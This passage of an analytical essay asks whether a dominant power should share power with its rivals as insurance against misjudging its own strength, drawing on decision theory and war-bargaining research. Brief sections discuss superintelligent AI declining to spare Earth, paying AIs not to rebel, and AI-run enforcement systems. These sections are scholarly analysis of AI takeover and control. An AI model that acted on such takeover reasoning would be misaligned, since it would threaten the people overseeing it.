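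worst outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worst outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². A 90% chance of an improvement then counts as 0.81, and a 10% chance counts as only 0.01.

Suppose a settlement has a premium of 15% and full coverage, and the chance of error is 10%. Inclusion guarantees 0.85. A risk-neutral party values exclusion at 0.90, so it excludes its rivals. A party that uses squared probability weights values exclusion at 0.9², or 0.81, so it includes them. Squaring lowers the break-even chance of error from 15% to 7.8%. With a premium of 5% and half coverage, the break-even chance falls from 9.5% to 4.9%.

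Buchak's theory does not require this much caution, and it also allows people to favour risk, for instance by using the square root of the probability. A party that did so would value exclusion at about 0.95 and would include its rivals only once the chance of error reached about 28%. Risk-weighted utility can therefore show that a ruler's caution is not irrational, but it gives no reason for caution to a ruler who favours risk.

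Critics object that people who follow the theory can end up worse off than necessary. Briggs (2015), reviewing Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, describes someone who prefers option A to option B but would prefer B after learning whether some event had happened, whatever the answer. A bookmaker could tell this person the answer and charge a fee for switching, or the person might pay not to hear it until after choosing.

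Buchak replies that a sensible person plans ahead and would not be tricked into paying the fee. Someone who settles on a plan at the start and keeps to it is safe from both tricks. A person who instead predicts their own later choices may still pay to stay ignorant, and Buchak argues that this is rational because they could not trust themselves to ignore the news. This result is awkward for a dominant party, whose main problem may be that it knows too little about its own strength.

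### Should an altruist be risk-averse?

A party may want power to do good with it, and the usual reasons for risk aversion may not apply to that aim. Zhao gives the example of a game show contestant who is playing for charity and has already won $50,000. The contestant can stop, or risk it all for a 10% chance at $1 million. Every $5 buys another mosquito net, so the last dollar does as much good as the first, and the gamble does twice as much good on average as stopping.

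Many people would still stop, and Zhao argues against stopping by appealing to long-run results. Suppose a rescue team can either save four trapped hikers for certain or take a 50% chance of saving all ten. Many people would choose to save the four. But if they had to choose one policy for a hundred such emergencies, nearly all of them would choose the gamble, because it would almost certainly save more people in total. Zhao concludes that we should make each decision by following the policy that is best in the long run. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, describes a class of such arguments. According to them, risk-averse and risk-neutral theories have the same implications in nearly all practical cases.

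These arguments work poorly for a contest over everything. Zhao's version requires many separate decisions with independent risks, and Zhao makes an exception for cases where the stakes of one decision far outweigh those of all the others. A party that loses control of its country, or of the future, has no later contests in which its luck can even out.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, distinguishes choices about one's own welfare from choices about other people's, and argues that we should reject risk aversion when others will bear the results. If that is right, a government may insure its own position, but it should not call this altruism when it expects the settlement to leave everyone else worse off.

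Motives described as altruistic can also include a concern with one's own role. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that someone who is risk-averse about the difference they personally make is not acting from pure benevolence, the desire for the world to be better. If a dominant party and its rival both want to cure the same diseases and are equally able to do it, giving up resources to guarantee that the dominant party takes part would protect its role but do nothing for patients.

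Greaves and colleagues do not make this objection to people who are cautious about how good the world is overall. A party could reasonably fear a future in which a cruel rival controls everything. Large altruistic projects can also have diminishing returns. Tomasik (2013) advises donors to be roughly risk-neutral when giving to large charities that can easily expand, but gives the opposite advice for small start-ups, partly because their first funds do more good than later ones. A party that might control nearly all resources could also exhaust its best projects.

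Forethought offers a different reason for an altruist to share. A party that is unsure of its own moral views should probably prefer a future in which groups with different values could compete, learn from one another and trade. A single ruler could impose mistaken values on everyone. This reason would remain even if the party were certain to win, so here sharing insures against being wrong about values rather than about power.

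### Settling early or waiting to learn more

A dominant party that doubts its strength could postpone the decision and gather evidence. Forethought argues that waiting has a downside, because the party should expect the surplus from a settlement to shrink.

The proof has two steps. First, a rational party's best guess about tomorrow's estimate of p is today's estimate, because if the party expected its estimate to rise, it would have raised it already. Second, the surplus is a concave function of p, so a move towards more uneven odds destroys more surplus than an equal move towards even odds creates. The average future surplus therefore cannot be larger than the present one.

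For example, suppose the stronger side has a 90% chance of winning, and new evidence is equally likely to lower this to 85% or raise it to 95%. The surplus is 6,016 units today. It will become about 7,484 if the chance falls or 3,689 if it rises, an average of 5,586.

The stronger side may still want to wait, because its bargaining position improves on average. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, a settlement today would give it about 6,989 units, while waiting would be worth as much to it as a guaranteed 7,141. But waiting would be worth only 2,630 to its rival, so if the rival offers 7,200 now and keeps 2,800, both do better than by waiting. Forethought uses this kind of side payment to argue that both sides should prefer an early deal, whatever the current odds.

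The proof assumes that the two sides share an unbiased estimate, so it does not fully apply to a party that has overestimated itself. A party that wrongly puts its chance of winning at 99% sees a surplus of only 879 units. If more evidence brought its estimate down to the true 90%, it would see a surplus of 6,016 units and become much easier to bargain with. Delay could therefore help if the evidence arrived before the contest ended.

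Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people would make permanent decisions before they were wise enough. Everyone who buys insurance accepts that they may later wish they hadn't, but it is worse to discover that their reasoning was bad from the start. Societies stop children from signing long-term employment contracts for this reason. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were unfamiliar with share markets and struggling with hyperinflation, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

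Leaders dividing the resources of a future they barely understand could make a similar mistake, especially if they relied on AI advice they could not judge. But refusing to settle can be just as permanent, because if one side wins outright, the loser cannot reconsider and the winner no longer needs a deal. Forethought tentatively favours early agreements between great powers, though it considers them the hardest kind to achieve, partly because nobody yet knows how to enforce them.

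Some safeguards would limit the damage from a bad agreement. The parties could commit only part of their future resources, let an agreed judge cancel terms that were clearly unwise when they signed, or set a time limit. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. But a time limit weakens the insurance. Both sides may race to be stronger when the term ends, and a dominant party that has lost its advantage by then would have to renegotiate as the weaker side.

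## What does inclusion cost if the advantage is real?

So far the premium has been a single number, c, but what a dominant party gives up depends on what it grants, how the recipients use it, and what the dominant party wants. A promise not to invade a neighbour and a veto over the national budget are both forms of inclusion, but the dominant party may give up nothing by making the promise and a great deal by granting the veto.

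### Four things a settlement can grant

The simplest thing a dominant party can grant is safety from attack. It gives up nothing if it had no wish to attack, and otherwise it gives up whatever it would have gained by conquest or threats. Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that two sides can be secure from each other even if one owns far more, so a rich state need not become poorer to make a poor one safe, but the article doesn't explain how the defences would work. Letting the weaker side build fortifications is harder to reverse than a bare promise of safety, which the stronger side can break at any time. When Sparta spared Athens, it made the Athenians pull down their walls, so it could still attack them later.

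A dominant party that shares resources gives up whatever it would have done with them. It can stop an annual payment, but it would need force to take back land where people have settled, and it cannot recover money that has already been spent. For early deals about future wealth, Forethought suggests capping what anyone can commit at perhaps 10% of their eventual claim. It also suggests restricting what people may do with the proceeds, for example by forbidding them to build weapons.

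Giving a weaker party a voice in decisions, such as a minority of seats in a parliament, mostly slows decisions down. Giving it a veto is a bigger concession because it can then block things the dominant party wants, or demand something in return for its consent. A veto is also hard to withdraw lawfully. If changing the constitution requires the weaker party's agreement, the dominant party can remove the veto only by breaking the settlement.

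Access to powerful technology differs from the other grants because a party that shares a design still has it. But the party loses its lead, which may be the reason it is dominant, and a rival could use the technology to overtake it. If a country runs a system itself and lets others use it, it can cut them off later, but it cannot take back the knowledge in designs it has handed over.

### A much larger pie

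Drexler's main argument for a low premium is that shares matter less when the total is about to grow enormously. Suppose two sides each own half of everything, and AI is about to multiply the total by a thousand. An even split would make each side 1,000 times richer, while taking 90% would make one side 1,800 times richer. Drexler thinks that difference would look small today compared with the gain from securing any large share, especially if taking more meant risking a war.

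On a logarithmic scale, the even split gives 92% of the gain that a 90% share would. If the total grew by only 50%, that figure would be 41%.

A logarithmic scale does not fully support Drexler's conclusion, as a footnote to the article acknowledges, because moving from a 50% share to a 90% share adds the same value however large the total is. Drexler relies instead on how people see their prospects. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would be much more eager to double that income than to receive $200 million instead of $100 million.

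That is plausible, but it describes people who are still living on $100,000. Drexler says the argument depends on people making a single decision before the growth. A dominant party that accepts an even split and later finds itself 1,000 times richer may notice that it could double its wealth by taking the other half. The premium would then look much larger than it did at signing.

People who are already very rich still seem to care about having more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) puts the wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Charity is different from settling with a rival, but if billionaires cared little about their last few billions, we would expect them to give more.

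Growth lowers the premium more reliably when the partner needs little. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses digital minds that could get far more well-being than humans from each unit of resources. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being would prefer to give these minds everything, but would lose only about 0.01% of what they wanted if humans received 0.01% of the resources. Because the future would be so rich, that share might still give humans more than 90% of what they would get from owning everything.

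In this example the premium is tiny even though the giver values every unit equally. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes a similar idea, which is to make AIs risk-averse so that modest payments could dissuade them from rebelling. But a partner that valued every unit equally would regard 0.01% as almost nothing and would have little reason to honour the bargain.

### Wanting different things

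Tomasik imagines two movements racing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Victory is worth 100 to either side and defeat is worth 0, so a fight at even odds has an expected value of 50 for each.

The ecologists may care more about large animals and species diversity than about the number of termites. The welfarists could therefore eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, starting with insects that the larger animals do not need. They could also keep some of every species and add lifelike robots that do not suffer. Tomasik supposes that this compromise would be worth 60 to each side, which is better for both than fighting.

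But a party whose advantage is real would win and get 100 rather than face even odds, so it gives up 40 by compromising. Even with full coverage, it would have to see a 40% chance that it was wrong about its advantage before accepting.

The example does show that a concession is cheaper when the two sides want different things. If their aims were exactly opposed, giving the rival 60 would cost the winner 60. Smaller concessions are cheaper still, because the winner can start with whatever matters least to it and most to the rival. Suppose the possible compromises lie on the curve

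x^1.36 + y^1.36 = 1

where x and y are the fractions of complete victory that each side gets. This curve passes through Tomasik's compromise, and on it the rival's first 10 points cost the winner only about 3.

Some trades could require almost no sacrifice. Forethought imagines a majority that would be content with a pleasant version of ordinary life and a minority that wants as much well-being as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and left every other galaxy to the minority, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

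Rivals who resemble each other may find it harder to trade. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different gods, and no use of their resources would honour both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

### What partners do with their share

Suppose the dominant party values resources in proportion to their amount and gives its partners a share s. Let v be the value it places on a unit in their hands, compared with 1 for a unit in its own. The premium is then

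c = s(1 − v)

The earlier examples assumed that v was 0, so anything the rivals received was a complete loss to the dominant party. If the partners receive 20% and spend it on things the dominant party considers half as good as its own projects, the premium is only 10%.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes how people can value each other's spending on moral public goods, which are things many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy and value private projects a thousand times as much as a cause they all share. Without an agreement, everyone spends everything on private projects. If they all agree to fund the shared cause, each gives up one galaxy's worth of private projects and gets a million galaxies' worth of the cause, which is a thousand times better by each person's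 own standards.

Forethought concludes that spreading power widely can create very large gains if people can coordinate. But these gains go to people who would otherwise control one galaxy each. A ruler with the same tastes who could keep all one million galaxies would get a thousand times more from private projects than from the shared cause.

The same is true of less extreme inequality. If everyone contributes in proportion to their wealth, a party that owns 80% of everything gets 1.25 units of the shared cause for each unit it pays in, so it gains from the agreement only if it values the cause at least 80% as highly as its own projects. Moral public goods therefore give an impartial observer a good reason to want power spread widely, but they do little to lower the premium for a dominant party that mainly cares about its own projects.

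The partners also have to pay for the shared cause, and each would prefer that the others did. In one of Forethought's calculations, 10 billion people share $100 trillion equally. They spend nothing on the shared cause if they cannot coordinate and $99 trillion if they can. Forethought looked for voluntary contracts to solve this problem, found none that seemed reliable, and favours governments with the power to tax. If a settlement distributes wealth without creating such a government, the dominant party may pay the full premium and get none of the gain. Shared causes can even get less money than under a single owner, because one owner may run out of private wants sooner than millions would.

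### Partners who do harm

The dominant party may also find its partners' projects abhorrent. If it thinks they are as bad as its own are good, v is −1, and giving the partners a 20% share loses it 40% of the value it would get from keeping everything. If it thinks they are ten times as bad, even a 1% share loses it 11%. It could forbid the uses it hates most, but the share would then be worth less to the partners.

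Extortion could do more harm than anything the partners want to do. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. She can do this without wanting to hurt animals, and Bob is worse off than if she had never had the means to hurt them.

Suppose a partner receives 10% of everything and threatens to spend a tenth of its share on something the dominant party considers twenty times as bad as its own projects are good. For the dominant party, that would be as bad as losing 20% of everything, so it might give up almost that much to prevent it. Together with the partner's original 10% share, the premium could then approach 30%.

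Forethought says it has not studied threats closely. Researchers have published little about them, partly because they fear that spreading their work would make threats more common. A law against extortion would help, but Forethought doubts that every party would accept one that worked. The risk is greatest for a party that thinks suffering is much worse than happiness is good, because its partners could use few resources to cause it a large loss.

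### Rank and power over others

Some people want to have more than their rivals. One of Forethought's examples is a person who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic competitor. If such a party could have everything but gives its rival 20%, its lead falls from 100 percentage points to 60, a drop twice the size of the gift.

Drexler thinks growth can partly solve this problem, because everyone could live well even if wealth stayed very unequal. A party that only wanted to be the richest could give away enough to make its rivals comfortable and still be by far the richest. Drexler concedes that the desire for power over other people "remains problematic". A ruler may give up very little wealth in a settlement but lose the ability to command, because people with secure incomes and legal protection can refuse orders.

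### More vetoes, longer wars

A veto can also harm a party that doesn't want to command. For *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, Cunningham (2006) collected monthly data on all the parties to each civil war that began after the Second World War. Wars lasted longer when more parties, or "veto players", had to approve a settlement, and the correlation was strong. Cunningham argues that this happens because fewer agreements satisfy everyone, the parties know less about one another, alliances shift, and each party has a reason to hold out for better terms.

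According to *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2011), a chapter of Cunningham's later book, a civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two. The chapter compares Rwanda, where the two combatants began talks early and signed an agreement, with Burundi, where negotiations lasted a decade. But Rwanda's agreement collapsed within a year, and genocide followed.

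This evidence applies only loosely to vetoes that a settlement creates. In *Testing the effect of veto players on duration*, another chapter of the book, Cunningham counts parties that have the military capacity to continue the conflict alone. Such a party could still block peace if it were left out of the talks. But if the dominant party's advantage is real, no rival can hold out against it by force, so writing a veto into the settlement would create a new obstacle. Long wars may also give more armed groups time to form, which would explain part of the correlation.

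How much the dominant party loses by granting a veto also depends on who holds it. *Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham 2010) found that civil wars last substantially longer when other states intervene to pursue goals of their own. These states suffer less from the fighting than the country's own people do, so they have less reason to compromise. The dominant party is therefore likely to lose less if deadlock hurts the veto holder as much as it hurts the dominant party.

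Even cooperative veto holders cause delays. If each would approve nine proposals in ten, and their objections were unrelated, a group of four would unanimously approve only 66% of proposals, and a group of ten only 35%.

### Is a tiny cost a reason to pay?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises the idea that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. To let sunlight through to Earth, the AI would have to give up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault can easily afford that, but he will not give someone $77 unless he wants to.

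Yudkowsky adds that the hope of trade may not be a reason for inclusion either. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but a strong country might gain more by taking the other's land than by trading with the people who live on it.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats a small premium as sufficient. Premise 4 alone gives the dominant party no reason to share, but the insurance argument does, because the party may have overestimated its power. If it gave up the same tiny fraction and received full coverage, it would break even if the chance of that error were about one in 2.2 billion. With one-tenth coverage, the break-even chance would be about one in 220 million.

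However, the recipient must be able to provide the coverage. If Arnault gave $77 to a stranger who would never have power over him, the gift would not insure him against anything. He also could not give $77 to everyone who asked, because his money would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts. A dominant party therefore needs some reason to think that a particular recipient could one day protect it, or would otherwise take revenge.

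### Which grants are cheap, and for whom

The same grant can be cheap for one dominant party and very expensive for another, depending on what each wants most:

| Grant | Comfort and security | As many resources as possible | Power over others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety from attack | Cheap | Cheap, unless the rival holds resources it wants | Expensive, because people who are safe can disobey |
| Share of resources | Cheap, even if fairly large | Costs about its own size if the partner's projects are worthless to it | Cheap only if too small to make the partner independent |
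| Minority voice | Cheap | Cheap | Moderate, because it gives opponents a platform |
| Broad veto | Expensive if it blocks defence | Expensive if it slows growth | Very expensive |
| Use of technology that the dominant party can switch off | Cheap | Cheap, and possibly profitable | Cheap, because it makes the partner dependent |
| Designs for powerful technology | Expensive if they help a rival attack | Expensive if the lead was profitable | Very expensive |

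These entries assume that the partner will not use what it is granted for extortion or for projects the dominant party abhors. If it might, giving it a share of resources can lead to large losses in every column.

Suppose a party that wants resources offers safety, a small share, a minority voice and technology that it can switch off, at a total premium of 2%. With half coverage, this settlement breaks even at about a 4% chance of error. Adding a broad veto that raised the premium to 10% would raise the break-even chance to about 18%. The party could keep the premium down by limiting the veto to matters that affect the partner much more than itself, such as the partner's religion or local government. A party that wants power over others can offer much less at a low premium, and for many such parties premise 4 is false.

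## Would the settlement protect a party that turned out to be weaker?

Even if a settlement requires only small concessions, it is poor insurance if it doesn't protect a dominant party that turns out to be weaker than it thought. That party keeps its agreed share only if its rival lets it, and by then the rival has the power to take more. The protection can fail in four ways: the rival breaks its promise, the rival never makes one, the concessions strengthen the rival, or the dominant party bargains its protection away.

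### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the chapter of *Leviathan* that contains the law against pride, Hobbes introduces the Foole, a character who accepts that people make agreements but asks why they should keep one when they would gain by breaking it. The Foole is thinking especially of a prize, such as a kingdom, so large that the winner could ignore the reproaches and power of everyone else. A rival that discovers it is much stronger than the dominant party may be able to win such a prize.

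Hobbes answers that breaking an agreement is unreasonable because it foreseeably tends towards ruin, even if the person who breaks it gets lucky and escapes. Nobody can survive a state of war alone, so people need allies. Someone who openly thinks it reasonable to cheat allies can join or stay in an alliance only if the other members make a mistake, and nobody can count on such mistakes.

Hobbes limits this reply to cases where one side has already done its part, or where some power can compel the other to do so. An inclusive settlement can meet the first condition, because the dominant party may hand over a share years before it needs anything in return. On Hobbes's view, a rival also could not cite the dominant party's old wrongs as grounds for breaking the agreement, because wrongs serious enough to justify that should have stopped the rival from signing.

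Hobbes's reply to the Foole depends on the stronger party needing allies. In a world with several other powers, a rival that has only just overtaken the dominant party has reason to keep its word, because it still needs partners who trust it. But the reply gives little reason to a rival strong enough to rule alone. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* finds that the Foole's views differ only slightly from Hobbes's own, since the Foole borrows Hobbes's principle of self-interest.

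### Promises that a shift in power undoes

The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that two states can go to war even if they agree about their relative strength and fully understand each other's aims. War is costly, so some division of what they are disputing would leave both better off than fighting. But a state that is about to become stronger cannot commit itself to accepting that division later.

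Suppose 100 units are at stake, a war would destroy 20 of them, and the rival's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 30% to 70%. A war today would be worth 56 units to the dominant party and 24 to the rival, so both would prefer a permanent split of 65 to 35. But once its chance has risen, the rival could expect 56 units from a war and would accept nothing less, leaving the dominant party with at most 44. If the dominant party foresees this and cares about the long run, it does better by attacking now.

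In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) derives the general result that bargaining breaks down in this way when power shifts in a single step by more than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight. In this example, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning.

Fearon applies this reasoning to 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but once it was stronger it would have been tempted to break the promise, so the promise was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* extends the argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI, and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of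 pre-emptive war.

A party with an illusory advantage does not see the change coming, so it has no reason to attack first. It signs the settlement and learns the truth later. If the two sides had agreed on 65 to 35, and a war would still destroy 20 units, the dominant party could then hope to keep the following (author's own calculation):

| Rival's true chance of winning a war | Most the dominant party can keep | Fraction of its agreed share |
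|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 92% |
| 70% | 44 | 68% |
| 90% | 28 | 43% |
| 100% | 20 | 31% |

This protection comes from the losses a war would cause, not from the settlement. A party that had excluded its rival could still avoid war by offering the same concessions, because fighting would bring the same losses. A settlement works as insurance only if it makes the rival take less than it could, or if it prevents reprisals.

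People often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why this may not help. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim could never retaliate, so the prospect of future dealings deters neither of them. Repeated dealing can therefore protect a weakened party only if that party would survive the first breach.

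### A rival that knows it is strong

Health insurers worry about adverse selection, in which people who know they are ill are the most eager to buy insurance. In an inclusive settlement, the rival acts as the insurer, and it may know more about the risk than the dominant party does. If the rival knows that the dominant party's advantage is illusory, it will refuse a small share.

Suppose 100 dominant parties each offer their rivals 5%, and ten of them are wrong about their strength. The ninety weak rivals accept and the ten strong ones refuse, so ninety parties give up 5% for protection they did not need, while the ten that needed it get none. An offer of 40% might satisfy the strong rivals too, but even if it gave full protection, giving away that much would be justified only if the chance of error were at least 40%. Here the chance is 10%, so neither offer is worth making as insurance.

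The problem disappears if the rival also overestimates the party's power. The rival may then accept a small share, so the party can get protection while conceding little, but the rival will be tempted to break the agreement when it discovers its own strength.

One reply is that a refused offer warns a party that its rival may be strong. Suppose strong rivals refuse a 5% share nine times in ten, while weak ones refuse it two times in ten, out of pride or in the hope of getting more. Among the same 100 rivals, nine of the ten strong ones and eighteen of the ninety weak ones would refuse. A party that meets a refusal should raise its estimate of the chance that it is wrong from 10% to one in three. That is the break-even chance for a 20% premium with half coverage, so the party has grounds to consider a much better offer.

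The warning loses its value if weak rivals learn to imitate strong ones. Once they know that refusing brings a better offer, they have a reason to refuse, and if they refuse as often as strong rivals do, a refusal is no longer evidence of strength.

Leaders may also ignore the warning. Fearon argues that if they took it seriously, diplomatic records should show them reasoning that the other side's firmness makes their own victory less likely. He knows of no clear example from any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their views about how willing an opponent is to fight.

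Japan attacked Russia in 1904 and won the war. Russia's dealings with Japan beforehand show how a dominant party can miss signs that it is weaker than it thinks. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. When the two countries exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria in 1903, Russia made no real compromises, because its leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack and would have to settle for less. Japan's chief of staff put his own side's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence than the Russians and knew how much their army had improved. Telling the Russians this would not have helped, since they had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it easier to defeat.

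A refusal can also mean that the rival wants more than anyone would give, in which case no acceptable concession would protect the weaker party. Powell notes that Britain and France made growing concessions to Hitler during the 1930s, and that Britain grew surer that it faced an enemy it was unwilling to satisfy. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East.

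### Concessions that strengthen the rival

In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon, one of their main reasons was fear that Stalin would use the islands to press them for more. Finland was the weaker side and probably knew it. A dominant party that has overestimated its strength could make the kind of concession Finland refused without noticing the danger.

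The break-even formula assumes that including a rival does not change the party's chance of error. If a party has a 15% chance of turning out to be weaker, giving away 5% with half coverage is worthwhile. But if the concession itself raised that chance above about 21%, the party would do better to exclude its rival. A grant of land, weapons or technical knowledge could easily raise it that much, while a grant of religious freedom probably would not.

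Handing over power in small steps is less likely to start a war, but it may not protect anyone. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also affects who would win a war. If each transfer changes the odds only slightly, the two never fight. One keeps demanding a little more, and the other keeps agreeing because fighting would be no better. War can break out if giving up a single piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds suddenly. Powell finds that this jump has to be fairly large when war is destructive. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the odds must change by at least 25 percentage points. Even without a war, a dominant party could lose most of its share through a long series of concessions.

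### Betting on one's own strength

Even a settlement that both sides honour can leave the weaker side unprotected if its terms depend on who turns out to be right. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both. An agreement is Pareto-optimal if no change to it would benefit one party without harming the other. Critch proved that if each party judges the agreement by its own beliefs, a Pareto-optimal agreement must shift priority over time towards whichever party better predicted what the machine would observe. The reasoning also applies to treaties and companies.

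*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake. Alice is 90% sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Suppose they agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each then expects 90% of 30, or 27, so both prefer this agreement to an even split, although one of them is certain to get nothing.

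The same reasoning applies when the parties disagree about which side is stronger instead of the colour of the cake. A dominant party that is 90% sure it is stronger, facing a rival that is equally sure of the opposite, would rather agree that the stronger side takes everything than accept an even split. If its true chance of being stronger is only 50%, this agreement is worth 15 to it, and it has turned down a guaranteed 20. It has also given up the protection it would need if it turned out to be weaker. Such a term might look harmless. For example, a rule that reallocates votes every ten years according to economic output would appeal to a country that is sure it will grow fastest.

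In a long agreement, the loss can build up gradually. Each party's weight changes in proportion to the probability it had given to what happened. Suppose ten events occur in a row, each of which the rival had considered 60% likely and the dominant party 40% likely. If the two started with equal weight, the rival would end up with about 58 times the dominant party's weight. *Complete Class* describes this as a betting market in which the parties bet their voting stake instead of money.

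Critch does not recommend running agreements this way, and described a trade-off between fairness and cooperation in an interview with Filan (2020). Letting people bet on their own false beliefs makes them more willing to sign, but they can end up far worse off than they expected. The theorem assumes that both parties know what the other believes and still disagree, so sharing information before signing might remove the bet. The parties also don't have to seek a Pareto-optimal agreement, and can fix their shares in advance instead.

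*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test that would identify terms of this kind. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it and there is some belief they could all share under which they would all still prefer it. Alice and Bob's bet fails this test because Alice gains from it only if the chance of a red cake is above two in three, and Bob only if it is below one in three.

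The test still allows people with different beliefs to share risks. In one of the paper's examples, a computer scientist who is 90% sure that her company will succeed gives an investor half the profits in return for funding. The investor thinks the chance is only 30%, but both would still accept the deal if the investor also put it at 90%.

A mediator could use this test to remove terms that appeal to the parties only because they disagree. But the test would not make an overconfident party want the even split, because that party would still expect 27 from the bet.

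### Growing in step, with inspections

No court can enforce a settlement between great powers, so each side needs its own reasons to comply. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small violations before they become large ones. This works only if each side can see what the other has, if no single violation would be decisive (which rules out the gunslingers' problem), and if both care enough about their future dealings.

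Cold War arms control treaties are a partial precedent. SALT and START, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, relied on satellites and on-site inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences so each side remained vulnerable to retaliation. But missiles are fairly easy to count, and Forethought worries that a state could secretly build up the technologies that would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

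Inspections would also help show whether the dominant party's advantage was real. That would make the party less likely to misjudge its own power, but it could reveal any weakness to the rival.

Staged renegotiation limits how much either side can lose at once. Forethought imagines a first agreement that covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and commits the parties to negotiate again near the end of that period. Like any time limit, this protects a weakened party only if the balance of power changes little between rounds. The Antarctic Treaty's review clause is a weak precedent because no signatory could have used Antarctica to dominate the others.

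### Self-binding and joint enforcement

A state that is growing stronger can sometimes make its promises believable by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon sees this in the older European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make matching gains. This approach requires a kind of power that one state can transfer to another, such as land.

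Forethought also considers binding devices that use AI. Each side could hand control of retaliation to a system that would punish violations even when doing so no longer helped that side. This would resemble the "Dead Hand" mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, except that the system could respond in proportion. Alternatively, each side could install a system that would damage that side if it broke the agreement. These devices would work only if each side could verify what the other's system would do. Nobody has tried them in a settlement between great powers.

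A joint enforcer would be stronger than either party. In the past, any force powerful enough to police great powers would have been a prime target for capture. Forethought thinks that an army run by jointly designed AI systems could in principle resist tampering and be easy to verify, but this too is untested. A milder option is to merge functions until separation becomes painful, as European Union members did with trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currency. This approach has a long record, but not where one member was about to gain a decisive military lead.

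Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these mechanisms could hold a resource-sharing deal between great powers together, but is "more hopeful than not".

### Keeping the ability to compete

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a race between two states to develop transformative AI, meaning a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The leader might offer to pay the laggard to stay out. The laggard would refuse, because once the leader was far enough ahead, it could stop paying without fear that the laggard would catch up.

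Sharing technology can succeed where payment fails. The leader passes on an older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research of its own. The gap stays constant, so the laggard can always start racing again if the leader stops sharing. The arrangement can survive imperfect monitoring, but in some cases the gap must be neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, both sides cooperate when the gap is two discoveries. The laggard prefers to race when the gap is one, and the leader prefers to race when it is three or more.

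The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that agree not to pursue nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager consider it remarkably successful, since about 40 countries could build such weapons and only nine have. They acknowledge that alliances also contributed.

In the model, the leader's promise protects the laggard. A dominant party that has lost its lead would be in the laggard's position, so the promise would protect it only while it could still threaten to catch up. That party therefore has a reason to keep some independent capacity whatever the settlement's terms, even though its rival may see that capacity as a threat.

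### Institutions that restrain the strong

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines what the winners of major wars do with their new power. It argues that the kind of order they can build depends on whether they can make commitments and restrain themselves. After 1945 the United States worked through institutions such as NATO, which gave weaker allies a regular say and made American promises easier to believe. In a review of the book, Roland (2003) reads Ikenberry as optimistic that the United States had found a workable formula for a stable order.

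In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praises the book as a first step but doubts that "binding institutions" such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit the strongest state's power. If he is right, a dominant state has little reason to expect them to limit a state that overtakes it.

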